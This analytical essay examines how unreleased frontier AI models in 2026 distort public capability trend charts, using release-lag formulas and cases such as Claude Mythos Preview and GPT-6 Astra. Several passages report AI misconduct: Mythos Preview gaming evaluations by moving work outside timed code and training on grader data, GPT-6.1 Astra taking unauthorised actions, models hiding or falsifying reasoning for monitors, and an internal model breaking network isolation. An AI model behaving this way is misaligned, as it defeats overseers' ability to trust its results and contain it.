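| 7 April | Anthropic published the system card and opened the model to partners | A date and the developer's own scores |
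| 8 May | METR added the early version to its chart | A time horizon of at least 16 hours |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a later model with safeguards, to the public | A general ECI for Fable 5 |

According to Anthropic's system card, the company held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use the model widely, to get some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. This was its first such review.

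The end of training is the hardest step to put a date on. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, described a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished items. According to the draft, training was complete, but it isn't clear when it ended. The staff received an early version on 24 February, so internal use may well have started before training ended. Release lag could therefore be shorter when measured from the end of training than from the first internal use.

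Without the leak, the public would have first heard of the model on 7 April, six weeks after Anthropic's staff got it. Anthropic decided against general sale largely because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave organisations that maintain important software access for cybersecurity work only. AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the model as a "gated research preview". Anthropic says its safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. Trackers got their information because Anthropic chose to publish it, including in its first system card for a model not on general sale.

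METR's chart includes the model, although only partners could use it on 8 May. METR evidently made an exception to its policy of waiting until a model is public, or counts an announced model as public enough. The value on the chart is also a lower bound, both because METR tested an early version and because its tasks could not reliably measure beyond 16 hours.

### Why Mythos Preview set no record in Epoch's index

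Mythos Preview was not among the models that set records on the general ECI, at least up to September. Fable 5 was the only Anthropic model to set one in the previous two years. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* lists "Claude Mythos Preview (Early)" among the models with a cybersecurity score but no general score, and explains that such models can have fewer than the four benchmark results required for a general score.

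That explains the early version, but it is less clear why the version that partners received in April set no record, since Anthropic's system card covers about fifteen public tests, including the science test GPQA Diamond and the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Some of these may not be among Epoch's 41 benchmarks. On others the model may have scored above 0.9, which is too high to count towards the minimum of four. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its own index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left the model's score on that index very uncertain. The model may therefore have been missing partly because the tests were too easy for it, although Epoch hasn't given this as the reason.

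If Mythos Preview would have got the same ECI as Fable 5 (162.5 in the September table), omitting it left the 7 April record of 158.6 too low by 3.9 points. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), which would have cut the error to 0.8 points until Fable 5 came out. The true error may have been smaller. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis based only on public scores, puts Mythos Preview a month or two ahead on many high-quality benchmarks, or roughly 1 to 2 points at the recent rate of progress.

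Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines results from about fifteen benchmarks into a single score, the "Cyber ECI". Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The April version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

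Epoch took many of the scores from other publications, including leaderboards, developers' system cards, and charts by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. It had to read some values off the AISI charts. This method loses information. AISI reported that the April version completed a simulated network attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch had to leave this result out because AISI gave no average for how far the model got.

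*How good is Mythos?* found that Mythos Preview was essentially tied with GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity tests, which seems to contradict a lead of several months. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, and that several tests were too easy to separate the April version from GPT-5.5. A tracker with a single row called "Mythos Preview" would have mixed two models of quite different strength.

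### GPT-6.1 Astra, a cancelled release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model sometimes did things it was not authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour rather than weak results, so the model may well have been good enough to set a record.

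The gap, if there was one, was probably short. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model. If GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable as the cancelled model, the record was too low for between 17 and 47 days, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have been released. The version numbers suggest that it is, but they don't measure capability. Making a model behave well might also require giving up some capability.

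A tracker can do little with GPT-6.1 Astra except record that it existed. Epoch's table already has a row of this kind for AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system, listed as "Unreleased" with the date 8 May 2026 and no ECI. A similar row for GPT-6.1 Astra could include the reason for the cancellation and the date the press reported it. The model couldn't be included in any trend, but the row would show readers that OpenAI's line has a gap in the autumn of 2026. Even this won't always be possible, because a company can cancel a model before anyone outside has heard of it.

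### Public models with some abilities blocked

A developer can also release a model publicly while withholding some of its capabilities. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding* (2026) notes that the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both of the later GPT-6.2 models reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

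When an outsider tests such a model on hacking tasks, the filter usually lowers its score, because benchmarks count refusals as failures. Suppose the model solves 60 of 100 tasks and fails 15, and the filter blocks the other 25. The reported score will be 60%, but without the filter the model could have scored anywhere from 60% to 85%. If the tester reports refusals separately, a tracker can record both ends of that range. Otherwise it can record only the lower bound, and readers may take 60% for the model's real ability.

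The range's accuracy depends on how well the tester can recognise a block. A flat refusal is easy to spot, but if the safeguard passes the task to a weaker model without notice, or makes the answer vaguer, the tester may conclude that the model couldn't do the task and set the upper end too low.

A filter that stops only cyberattacks should hardly change a model's score on Epoch AI's general ECI, because Epoch says the index's benchmark pool contains almost no cybersecurity tests. The filter would lower scores on the current Cyber ECI, for which Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks. The best remedy is a test by someone with approved access. AISI's runs on Mythos Preview gave Epoch usable scores for a model that the public couldn't use, and a similar test of an unfiltered Astra would give a tracker a dated score instead of a lower bound.

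### Mathematics from models nobody outside can use

Some abilities reach the public only as finished work. In 2026 the clearest examples came from mathematics.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, describes how an unreleased research version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from some simple and well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the share of points proven to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the paper, two outside experts examined it at short notice, and Claude also wrote a version of the proof that a computer can check.

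OpenAI followed on 6 October with a much larger batch. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the company warned of possible errors in results it had not made computer-checkable. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Even with a Lean proof, a person must check that the theorem in the code is the one in the title. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* said in November that confirming the batch could still take some time. The figure of 722 is therefore the number of claims, and fewer have been confirmed.

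On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he published no version for human readers, because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The checks on this proof were unusually thorough. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

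- the statement is the standard one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it;
- dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file;
- two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement;
- several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

Using several checkers matters because any one may have a bug. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false argument. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre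 passa il controllo* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still lists the problem as unsolved. The listing doesn't indicate doubt about the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

None of these checks concerns Claude. The evidence for its part comes mainly from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that sells it. He says he steered the research towards a promising approach and that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that his announcement did not name the version of Claude. Mills identified it as an unreleased research version. The August paper makes this plausible, since Anthropic had already set such a model to work on the same problem, but a tracker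 should label it as one journalist's attribution.

A tracker could record the proof as a lower bound on capability, since it shows that by 20 November 2026 one expert working with some version of Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks, so if he used the same version throughout, it existed by about 9 October. The failure in August is also worth recording, because unsuccessful attempts rarely become public. The change between August and November could reflect progress in the model, or Alpöge may simply have spent more time and computing power on the problem, or had a better idea of where to look.

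Such a result can be very expensive to produce, and readers can't tell the cost from the proof. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on the equations of fluid flow. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the reported cost as $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. The same model might have found nothing with a budget of $1,000.

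Epoch AI found that 21 organisations reported 262% more serious software security flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline, soon after Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached partners. The rise may reflect a stronger model, but it may also reflect more searching, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to finding such flaws.

### Should trackers chart a developer's own scores?

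A developer's own scores for a model nobody else can use arguably don't belong on a public chart, because the developer can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI's own tests and the independent leaderboards offset this for public models, but a closed model may have no independent results.

Honest mistakes are also a problem. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited how much text some models could take in at once, and it had to rerun its tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also cheated in two ways that Anthropic hadn't seen before in these tests. It moved work out of the part of a program that the test was timing, and in a forecasting task it found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic excluded runs that failed its checks and had people review every run with a maximum score. Nobody outside Anthropic could have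 repeated the tests to find any cheating it missed.

Leaving the scores out also has a drawback, because the record will be too low whenever the closed model is the best one. It doesn't stop people from charting the scores either. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* takes AECI values from a chart that Anthropic published without the underlying numbers, and converts them into METR time horizons. Anthropic warns that few tests and models link the AECI to the public index. It estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend line. A careful tracker could at least print such warnings next to the scores.

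Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview offer one test of how far to trust a developer. The company claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch's review supported the claim about exploiting flaws but left the claim about finding them uncertain, partly because earlier models were already good at it. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Independent evidence therefore clearly supported about half of what Anthropic claimed, which is enough to give the company's claims some weight but not to use them directly in a trend estimate.

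The objection justifies leaving a developer's own scores out of the fitted trend line until an outsider repeats the test, but not leaving them off the chart. A tracker could show them with a different marker and name the exact version tested. The objection also confuses unreleased models with self-reported scores. The public can't use Mythos Preview, but AISI's scores for it didn't come from Anthropic, so a tracker has no good reason to treat them as self-reported.

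## How long the internal frontier stays ahead

OpenAI had GPT-4 for months before releasing it in March 2023. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, about seven months before the release. The legal study *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives six months between the model becoming available inside OpenAI and its release. The two figures are consistent if OpenAI took about a month to turn the pretrained model into something its staff could use. OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and refinement before the release, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

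Buck and Anders also write that OpenAI kept o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview. This figure is less reliable than the one for GPT-4, because Q* may have been a method or an early prototype, much less capable than the o1 that customers got. Counting to the full release in December 2024 instead would make the lag 13 months.

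### The dated cases

Outsiders rarely know when a recent model finished pretraining. The earliest public date usually comes from an announcement, a system card or a report that someone was holding the model back. For instance, *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on AI Futures Notes from the group behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, mentioned around late June 2026 that the US government was restricting the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, so it had existed for at least two weeks by then, and probably for much longer.

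| Model | Starting event | Public release | Months between | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 | Buck and Anders |
| GPT-4 | First available inside OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 6 | *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* |
| o1 | Q* in existence, by November 2023 | 12 September 2024 (preview) | About 10 | Buck and Anders |
| o3 | Announcement, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 3.8 | Epoch AI |
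| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | None (partners on 7 April) | 1.4 to partners | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Under US restriction, by late June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | At least 0.5 | AI Futures Notes, Epoch AI |
| Model 2 | In internal use, by 15 July 2026 | None planned in August | Open | thezvi, Axios |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slowing its release, by 14 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 (start of rollout) | At least 0.7 | Axios |
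| Claude Fable 5.1 | Latest training data, June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Published results, 6 October 2026 | None by 24 November | At least 1.6 | Mills |

The months column can't be read as a trend because the starting events differ. For example, it doesn't show that OpenAI became ten times faster between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, because the August date for Astra shows only that the model existed by then.

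Fable 5.1 is the most informative of the recent releases. Its training data run into June, so Anthropic was still training it then and released it at most three months after training ended. The lag from the end of pretraining could be longer if Anthropic added the newest data at a later stage. Three months is still less than half of GPT-4's seven-month lag.

Leaving out models that have not been released makes the typical lag before release look too short. Statisticians call these cases censored because only the minimum length of the wait is known. Suppose a company releases three models after two months each and still has two others in-house after six. The released models average two months, but the average for all five will be at least 3.6 months.

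A model may also have no single public release date. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, because those companies had sometimes launched models late in the EU and UK or not at all. Claude Fable 5 may be a similar case. Epoch AI lists it as released on 9 June 2026, while AI Futures Notes describes US export controls that delayed its deployment. A tracker that uses the American date will understate the lag for people elsewhere.

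### One model, several lags

Even for a single model, the choice of starting event can change the measured lead by months. Claude Mythos Preview has enough public dates to show this. Anthropic never put it on general sale, so the last column measures the time until the release of Fable 5, the later model that the public could use.

| Starting event | Date in 2026 | Months to partner release, 7 April | Months to Fable 5, 9 June |
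|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | Probably before 24 February | More than 1.4 | More than 3.5 |
| First internal use | 24 February | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| First known outside test (METR) | March | 0.2 to 1.2 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| Public learns that the model exists | 26 March | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The pretraining date is an inference. Post-training, which shapes a model into an assistant, comes after pretraining, and the version Anthropic's staff received had presumably been through some of it. Only the month is available for METR's test, so those entries are ranges.

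A headline could therefore report a lag of under two weeks or over three and a half months, with correct dates in either case. Buck and Anders cite this model as a case of quick disclosure and say that Anthropic published test results one month after deploying it internally. By the dates in Anthropic's system card, it was six weeks. Outsiders could learn from those results roughly how good the model was, but they couldn't use it. The 3.5-month figure is the one to compare with GPT-4's six months of internal availability, because both intervals end when the model opened to the public.

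### From index points to months

Sometimes a developer discloses how far ahead a model is but not when it will release anything as good. Dividing the lead by the yearly rate of progress gives a rough lead in time:

lead in months = 12 × lead in points ÷ points per year

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 ECI points a year, a 1.5-point lead equals about 1.3 months of progress. If a developer progresses at that rate and keeps a model internal for six months while the public frontier does not advance, the model would be about 7 points ahead.

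The formula assumes steady progress, but the record score rises in jumps. The gap between open-weight and closed models can be used to check how much this matters, because Epoch AI measured that gap in both points and months. The formula converts the 8-point gap to 6.9 months. Epoch's direct estimate was four months, or six under its stricter rule for deciding that a model has caught up, so most of the disagreement comes from the choice of rule. This check is possible only for models that are behind, because an analyst can look up when the leaders had the same score. For an internal model that is ahead of everything public, the date when public models will match it is still in the future, so converting its lead to months is a forecast.

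Another problem with applying the formula to Model 2 is that its 1.5-point lead is on the AECI, an index Anthropic computes from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. The models come mostly from Epoch's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal. Neither index has a natural unit, so an AECI lead should be divided by an AECI slope. If Anthropic doubled every AECI value, the lead would become 3 points, but the yearly slope would double too and the lead in months would stay the same.

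Unfortunately, the AECI slope depends heavily on where Anthropic splits its trend line. With the slopes in *Over eight months of progress in two*, the 1.5 points convert as follows:

| AECI slope used | Points per year | Model 2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Before Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 1.2 months |
| After Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.8 | 0.6 months |
| After Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.4 | 0.3 months |

The steepest slope is the least reliable because it depends almost entirely on one jump, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The oldest slope gives nearly the same answer as Epoch's 14 points, but this may be a coincidence, since the AECI line covers only Anthropic's models and Epoch's covers the whole industry. "About a month or less" is as precise as the evidence allows, and it applies only to general ability.

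### Is the lag shrinking or growing?

Buck and Anders think competition has shortened the time companies hold models before release. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 for seven months because no competitor was close, but Buck and Anders doubt it could hold a leading model that long now. Companies now tend to release a model soon after training and evaluating it, so their employees learn little about capabilities before everyone else does.

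One median guess is that working inside an AI company is worth as much to someone working on AI safety as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This covers the value of all inside information, including how companies train models to behave well and how their managers react to warning signs, rather than release lag alone. The guess also compares insiders with a well-connected researcher who hears rumours and talks to company staff all the time. A tracker that can use only published evidence will be further behind than that researcher.

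Employees of AI companies see only part of the internal frontier. They know about their own company's models but have to wait for news of other companies' models, and companies keep some projects from their own staff. Early access also doesn't guarantee foresight. Buck and Anders recall that ChatGPT's reception surprised the people who had built it.

AI Futures Notes warns of the opposite trend, in which each delay to a public release widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can use. Safety testing and government restrictions usually apply to the public release, while the developer goes on using the model and builds the next one with it. The post recommends against delaying public deployment without also slowing development and internal use. It tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because society gets less time to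 prepare when capabilities arrive in large jumps.

Companies have other reasons to delay releasing a model. Rivals can use a public model to speed up their own research or train on its outputs (distillation). A very large model may also be affordable to run for a few thousand employees but far too expensive to offer to millions of customers, so a company could sell a smaller version and keep the full one for internal use. In cybersecurity, a delay may give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tools.

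In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 20 interviewees clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. Interviewees also saw pressures against keeping them internal, from the need to earn money, leaks by insiders, and a culture of boasting about new abilities. Twenty answers are too few to show how common these expectations are in the field.

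The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Buck and Anders expect the lag to grow again if one company pulls clearly ahead, perhaps because its AI is speeding up its research, since a secure leader has less need to release anything. The main question is whether competition still forces companies to release their best models. If it does, lags measured from the same event should keep falling, and a rival should soon match any model that stays private. Otherwise, more of the strongest models should have no release date, while weaker ones still come out on time.

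### How the cases of 2026 bear on the dispute

For models that companies mean to sell, the evidence favours competition. Fable 5.1 came out within three months of its latest training data. Rivals also closed part of the gap that Mythos Preview left. If that model was only 1 or 2 ECI points ahead of the public record in April, as *How good is Mythos?* suggests, then GPT-5.5 Pro gave the public something as good 58 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. If it was as good as Fable 5, the wait was 105 days. Either is much shorter than GPT-4's six months. (In cybersecurity the wait may have been far longer, because the public versions block many of those abilities.)

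A shorter lag doesn't mean a smaller gap in capability, however. Epoch AI's rate for models without extended reasoning suggests the frontier was rising by about 6 points a year when GPT-4 was waiting for release, so its six-month lag equals about 3 points. At 14 points a year, Mythos Preview's lag of 58 to 105 days equals 2.2 to 4 points. By this crude measure, the gap stayed about the same even though the lag roughly halved.

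The unreleased models, however, make it likely that the gap was growing by late 2026, although nobody outside the companies has measured by how much. Model 2 had no planned release, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 24 November Mills still described the models behind the year's mathematical results as unreleased. The internal frontier depends on the best model that exists, so these cases matter more than any number of prompt releases. Some of the apparent increase may come from better disclosure, because Anthropic only began publishing its Risk Reports in 2026 and a similar side model in 2023 might never have become public.

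The reasons for delaying release had also changed. OpenAI spent six months preparing GPT-4 and then released it. The insiders who spoke to Mills said researchers had not found a technical way to control the most advanced models, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. If so, a model that passes its safety tests may still be unsafe, so a company can't set a release date by estimating how long the tests will take.

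Some delays slow the internal frontier as well as public releases. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through its network isolation. Such a pause could delay a model already waiting for release by 11 days, but OpenAI wasn't training a stronger one during that time, so the delay needn't have widened the capability gap between internal and public models.

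## Whether hidden models bias the slope of a trend or only its level

A public chart that lacks the newest internal models is too low, but it may still rise at the right speed. Level bias is an error in how high a trend line is at a given date, and slope bias is an error in how fast it rises. A line that is only too low makes every predicted date late by about the same amount, whereas a wrong slope causes errors that grow the further ahead a forecaster looks. The kind of bias hidden models cause depends mostly on whether the release lag is changing.

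### The lag formula

Let F(t) be the internal frontier at time t, and let L(t) be the release lag, counted from the day a capability first exists inside a developer. The public has today what the best developer had L(t) ago, so the public frontier is

P(t) = F(t − L(t))

and, by the chain rule of calculus, its slope is

P′(t) = F′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t))

The first factor is how fast internal models were improving when they first reached today's public capability. In the second factor, L′(t) is how fast the lag is changing. For example, if the lag grows by one month over a year, L′ is 1/12. If the lag is steady, L′ is zero and the second factor is 1, however long the lag is.

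The table shows four hypothetical cases over one year. The internal rate is 14 points a year in every row except the last, matching the rate Epoch AI measured on public models. In the last row, it rises steadily from 14 to 28 points a year.

| Case | Lag, start and end | Internal rise | Public rise | Gap, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant lag | 4 and 4 months | 14 points | 14 points | 4.7 and 4.7 points |
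| Growing lag | 1 and 4 months | 14 points | 10.5 points | 1.2 and 4.7 points |
| Shrinking lag | 10 and 3 months | 14 points | 22.2 points | 11.7 and 3.5 points |
| Constant lag, faster internal progress | 6 and 6 months | 21 points | 15.8 points | 7 and 12.3 points |

A constant lag shifts the public trend line down without changing its slope. With the growing lag, public models at the start of the year match the internal frontier of one month earlier, 1 December, and those at the end of the year match the frontier of four months earlier, about 1 September. Twelve months of public releases cover only nine months of internal progress, so the public slope is 25% too low. With the shrinking lag, the same twelve months cover nineteen months of internal progress, so the public slope is 58% too high, even though developers are working no faster than before.

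In the last case the lag is constant, but the public line still understates the current rate of improvement. At the end of the year the public line is rising at 21 points a year, which was the internal rate six months earlier, while the internal line is rising at 28, so the gap in points also grows.

The formula works for METR's time horizons if F counts doublings. With a doubling time of four months, a six-month lag hides one and a half doublings, so the best internal model's horizon would be 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the best public model's. If the public model's horizon were 16 hours, the internal model's would be about 45 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, the same lag would hide a factor of 1.8. A changing lag also distorts the measured doubling time. A true doubling time of four months would appear to be 5.3 months under the growing lag in the table and 2.5 months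 under the shrinking one.

A steady lag is a fairly minor problem for forecasting. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four growth curves fit METR's results about equally well. Models reach a horizon of one month of human work around September 2028 on the simplest curve, which has a constant doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), and around November 2027 on a curve that keeps steepening. A constant six-month lag would move both dates six months earlier for internal models, so it matters less than the choice of curve, which changes the date by about ten months.

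A shrinking lag can speed up the public line only until the lag reaches zero. To double the public slope by itself, the lag has to shrink by one month every month, so a ten-month lag would be gone in ten months. The lag can grow indefinitely, though. If every leading company stopped releasing better models, it would grow by a month each month and the public line would be flat.

### Models that never come out, and models that come out weaker

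The formula assumes that the public eventually gets each capability at full strength. A model that is never released has no lag of its own. This often matters little, because another model with the same capability is released later. Anthropic's Model 2, for instance, was only slightly ahead of models the company did release.

The slope can be wrong indefinitely if the leading developer keeps its whole line of best models private. The public chart then tracks the best developer that still releases its models. Suppose the leader improves by 20 points a year and that developer improves by 14. The chart will correctly show public models improving by 14 points a year, with no sign that the gap to the internal frontier is growing by 6 points a year.

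A company can also release a model on time with some of its abilities removed. Claude Fable 5, for example, is Mythos 5 with safeguards that, according to Anthropic, block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If D(t) is the number of points that such blocking removes from the public version, the public frontier becomes

P(t) = F(t − L(t)) − D(t)

and its slope falls by D′(t). A steady deduction lowers only the level. If the deduction grows from zero to 3 points over a year, a slope of 14 becomes 11. D also differs from test to test. It should be close to zero on a general index and could be large on a test of hacking, so a chart of public cybersecurity scores might show a slowdown in the middle of 2026 that came entirely from the safeguards.

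### How the newest models sway a fitted line

The formula treats progress as smooth, but companies release models at irregular intervals and trackers fit straight lines through a few data points. Models near either end of a line affect its slope most. If Claude Fable 5, the last of the thirteen record-setters in Epoch AI's September table, had scored 3 points higher, the slope would be about 0.7 points a year steeper. The same increase for GPT-5, near the middle, would change the slope by less than 0.1 points a year.

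Release dates also affect the slope. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back for three months and nothing else had changed, the fitted slope would be 13.3 instead of 14.2. Until more models come out, a fitted line can't show whether a change like this reflects one delayed model or a trend in the lag.

The slope over a short period is far more sensitive to a change in one score. The last five record-setters came out between December 2025 and June 2026. If Fable 5 had scored 3 points higher, a line fitted to those five would be steeper by about 5 points a year. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score extends about 3 points either way, so an error of that size would not be surprising.

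Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also warns that more frequent releases alone can make progress look faster. To guard against this, Epoch also drew straight lines between successive records and fitted its curves to the resulting daily values, so a month with four releases counts no more than a quiet one. Its main conclusions held with this method and with three other ways of preparing the data.

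### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of a speed-up around the time of the first reasoning models in 2024. The best fit was a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. In the September data, the highest ECI score rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and by 14 for reasoning models.

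Companies releasing their models sooner can't explain the change in the public slope. If internal progress had stayed at 6 points a year, a public slope of 14 would require the release lag to shrink by about 1.3 months every month, or 28 months over the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026. The longest lag anyone has suggested for a leading model is about 13 months, for o1.

A lag that first grew and then shrank would explain more. Suppose GPT-4's ability existed six months before its release and Fable 5's existed by 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. If internal models improved at a constant rate between those two dates, the rate would be about 10.5 points a year. That would require some company to have had a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet by January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, even though nobody released one until June 2024. There is no public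 evidence of such a model.

The three measures that accelerated don't give independent evidence against the lag explanation, because all three use release dates and largely the same models. A change in the lag would multiply all their slopes by the same factor. WeirdML is therefore the most useful of the four measures, because it showed no acceleration, which is hard to explain by a change in the lag and easier to explain by faster progress in particular fields. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't concentrated on. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

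### How Anthropic measures acceleration

Anthropic has access to something outsiders lack, its own private test results. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it introduced a "slope ratio" to check whether its models were improving faster than before. The calculation has four steps:

1. Anthropic scores models on the AECI, its internal version of Epoch's index.
2. It takes the best-scoring setting of each Claude model and drops any model that did not set a new Anthropic record.
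3. It picks one model as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the earlier part of the record and another to the later part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change in speed.
4. It repeats this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the latest.

The ratio for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Even the lowest value would mean that progress had nearly doubled in speed.

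The range is wide because there are so few points. Anthropic's line up to Opus 4.6 was fitted to eight models, according to a comment under *Over eight months of progress in two* that quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the later segment is little more than the step from that model to Mythos Preview, so its slope depends heavily on the two models' dates. Partners got Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6 came out. If Anthropic had waited until 9 June, the day it released Fable 5, the same step would have taken 124 days, and a ratio of 4.3 would have been about 2.1.

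Errors in the scores add to this. Anthropic draws its error bars by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were quite large, and they can't account for bias in which tests Anthropic tracks. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and outsiders can't try a different selection because most of the tests are private.

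Anthropic checked the upward bend in the index by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and by recalculating the index as it would have stood on each earlier release date. The second check matters because the newest model could always look like a break with the past when few hard tests exist for it. The bend remained, but its size varied significantly between versions.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, works through a scenario in which the time horizon doubles every month after Mythos Preview, while acknowledging that the model might be an outlier. Doubling every month would multiply the horizon by about 4,100 in a year, compared with 8 for a four-month doubling time. Projections therefore depend heavily on whether Mythos Preview reflects a change in the trend's slope or only a one-time rise in its level.

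### Anthropic's explanation for the bend

Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI research, because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. It accepted that its line had bent upwards but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused it:

- The people who made the main advances said in interviews that they had little help from AI models.
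- The slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI contribution came from earlier models.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power to test ideas. Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a factor of 2.
- Early claims that the model had made major discoveries by itself shrank when Anthropic looked into them.

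The interviews are the most direct evidence but the hardest to check, because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret, although it gave outside reviewers more information. The second reason is sound, but it leaves the question open for the next few models.

The productivity argument depends on a survey that others have interpreted very differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it approximately the only direct public evidence on how much AI was accelerating the work, and says Anthropic's statements are consistent with a very radical situation. Redwood asks for basic details such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering. METR later told Anthropic it suspected the staff's estimates were too high. If they were, Anthropic's conclusion is safer than it would appear from its own numbers.

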